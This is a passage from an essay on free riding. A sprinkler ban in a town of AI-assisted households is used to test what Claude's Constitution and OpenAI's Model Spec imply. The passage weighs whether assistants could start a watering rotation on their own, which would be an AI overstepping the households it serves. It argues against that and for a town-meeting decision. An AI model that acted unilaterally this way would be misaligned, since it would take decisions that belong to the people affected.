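The assistants would need to coordinate, though. If each one flipped a coin every evening to decide whether to water, 500 sprinklers would run on average, but on nearly half of all evenings more than 500 would run and the pressure would fail. If each assistant watered with a chance of 45 per cent instead, the pressure would fail on fewer than one evening in 1,000, and households would average about 10.44. A timetable based on odd and even house numbers does slightly better in theory. But if there are 500 houses of each kind, it leaves no margin, and one family that mixed up the dates could make the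 pressure fail for everyone. A sensible town would hand out perhaps 450 places and keep the rest in reserve.

The case for letting the assistants start a rotation on their own is that, if it includes all 1,000 households, it makes every household with a lawn better off and leaves the showers as they were. Arneson's stricter 2013 view even suggests that the ban isn't binding while such an improvement is available. But the 400 households without the assistant wouldn't know when their turn was. A second developer might also set up a rotation, and if one developer's assistant let 500 of its 600 users water while the other's let all 400 of its users do so, 900 sprinklers would run. And the town might prefer to use the spare capacity for something else, such as a playing field.

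So the people who hold back have to agree, and the users of one assistant can't agree for them. If the 600 agreed among themselves to take turns with the 500 places, they would only be agreeing to the third policy in the table. The developers can't agree on the residents' behalf either, because the restraint, and whatever room it leaves, belongs to the households.

Requiring unanimity seems too strict, since one family could then keep 999 others from watering, and fair play never required everyone's consent to the ban. Klosko proposed settling disputes about what people owe by democratic vote, and here the town meeting that passed the ban could amend it. Households without lawns should vote too, because they would suffer if the timetable failed. But a majority isn't enough to make an arrangement fair. The 600 users could outvote the other 400 and reserve every place for households that own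 the assistant, and the 400 would still have their complaint. A fair rotation has to be open to households that keep track of their turns without the assistant.

The assistants can still notice the spare capacity, work out a timetable, propose it at the meeting on their users' behalf, and run it once it passes. One assistant's proposal doesn't commit the others. Askell and colleagues, for instance, tell Claude that it needn't follow instructions from AI agents that act for other people. If another household's assistant says that tonight is Maya's turn, her assistant should check what the town decided before it opens the tap.

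### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, doesn't mention free riding in its sections on helpfulness and avoiding harm, and free riding isn't among the five values around which OpenAI organised the Model Spec in October. But both developers address related questions, and we can work out roughly what their guidance implies for Maya's lawn.

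Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Safety codes prevent harm, however, and one more sprinkler does none. Their factors for weighing a possible harm include its probability, its severity, the number of people it affects, and how much difference Claude's own action makes. A single evening's watering scores close to zero on all of these. But the values Claude has to weigh also include "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and respect for legitimate authority, which point the other way, along with people's autonomy. Their document doesn't rank these values, so Claude would have to use its judgement, and two careful readers could disagree about the sprinkler.

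The passage closest to fair play is about a much graver matter, the illegitimate seizure of power. People who seize power this way have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to think of itself as one, "perhaps many", of those hands and to refuse. A single soldier's refusal rarely stops a coup, so they are asking Claude to hold back even when doing so may change nothing. Their reason is that refusal preserves a check on power, not that Claude, or anyone it works for, owes something to the soldiers who have already refused.

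OpenAI's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, and a bare request for green grass is one of those. Care is the value that bears most on the ban. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. A ban that 950 households keep is clearly a social norm. But Constantin reports that most of the rules remain defaults, which users and developers can change. If following the town's norm is one of these defaults, GPT would give the third response and leave the sprinkler off until Maya told it otherwise.

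The law could change that. In March, OpenAI listed not breaking the law among the hard rules that no user can override, and Mowshowitz finds that the October version emphasizes it more. So GPT should probably refuse to water if the council made the ban a bylaw, but do as Maya says if a residents' club passed it. The difference matters much less for fair play, because the neighbours' lawns are equally dry in both cases.

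Mowshowitz also notes a change in how GPT should handle side effects. It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it suspects that it is in a test, but users can now override the principle that it should control them and tell the user about them. This makes no difference to Maya on an ordinary evening, because her sprinkler doesn't affect anybody's shower. It could matter a great deal with 600 users, since each could waive the principle for a side effect that they only produce together.

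Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that in many of its examples several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict. Maya's lawn would be a better example because faithfulness to what she wants favours watering, while care for the neighbours' norm favours holding back. Harm minimisation favours neither until the 501st sprinkler.
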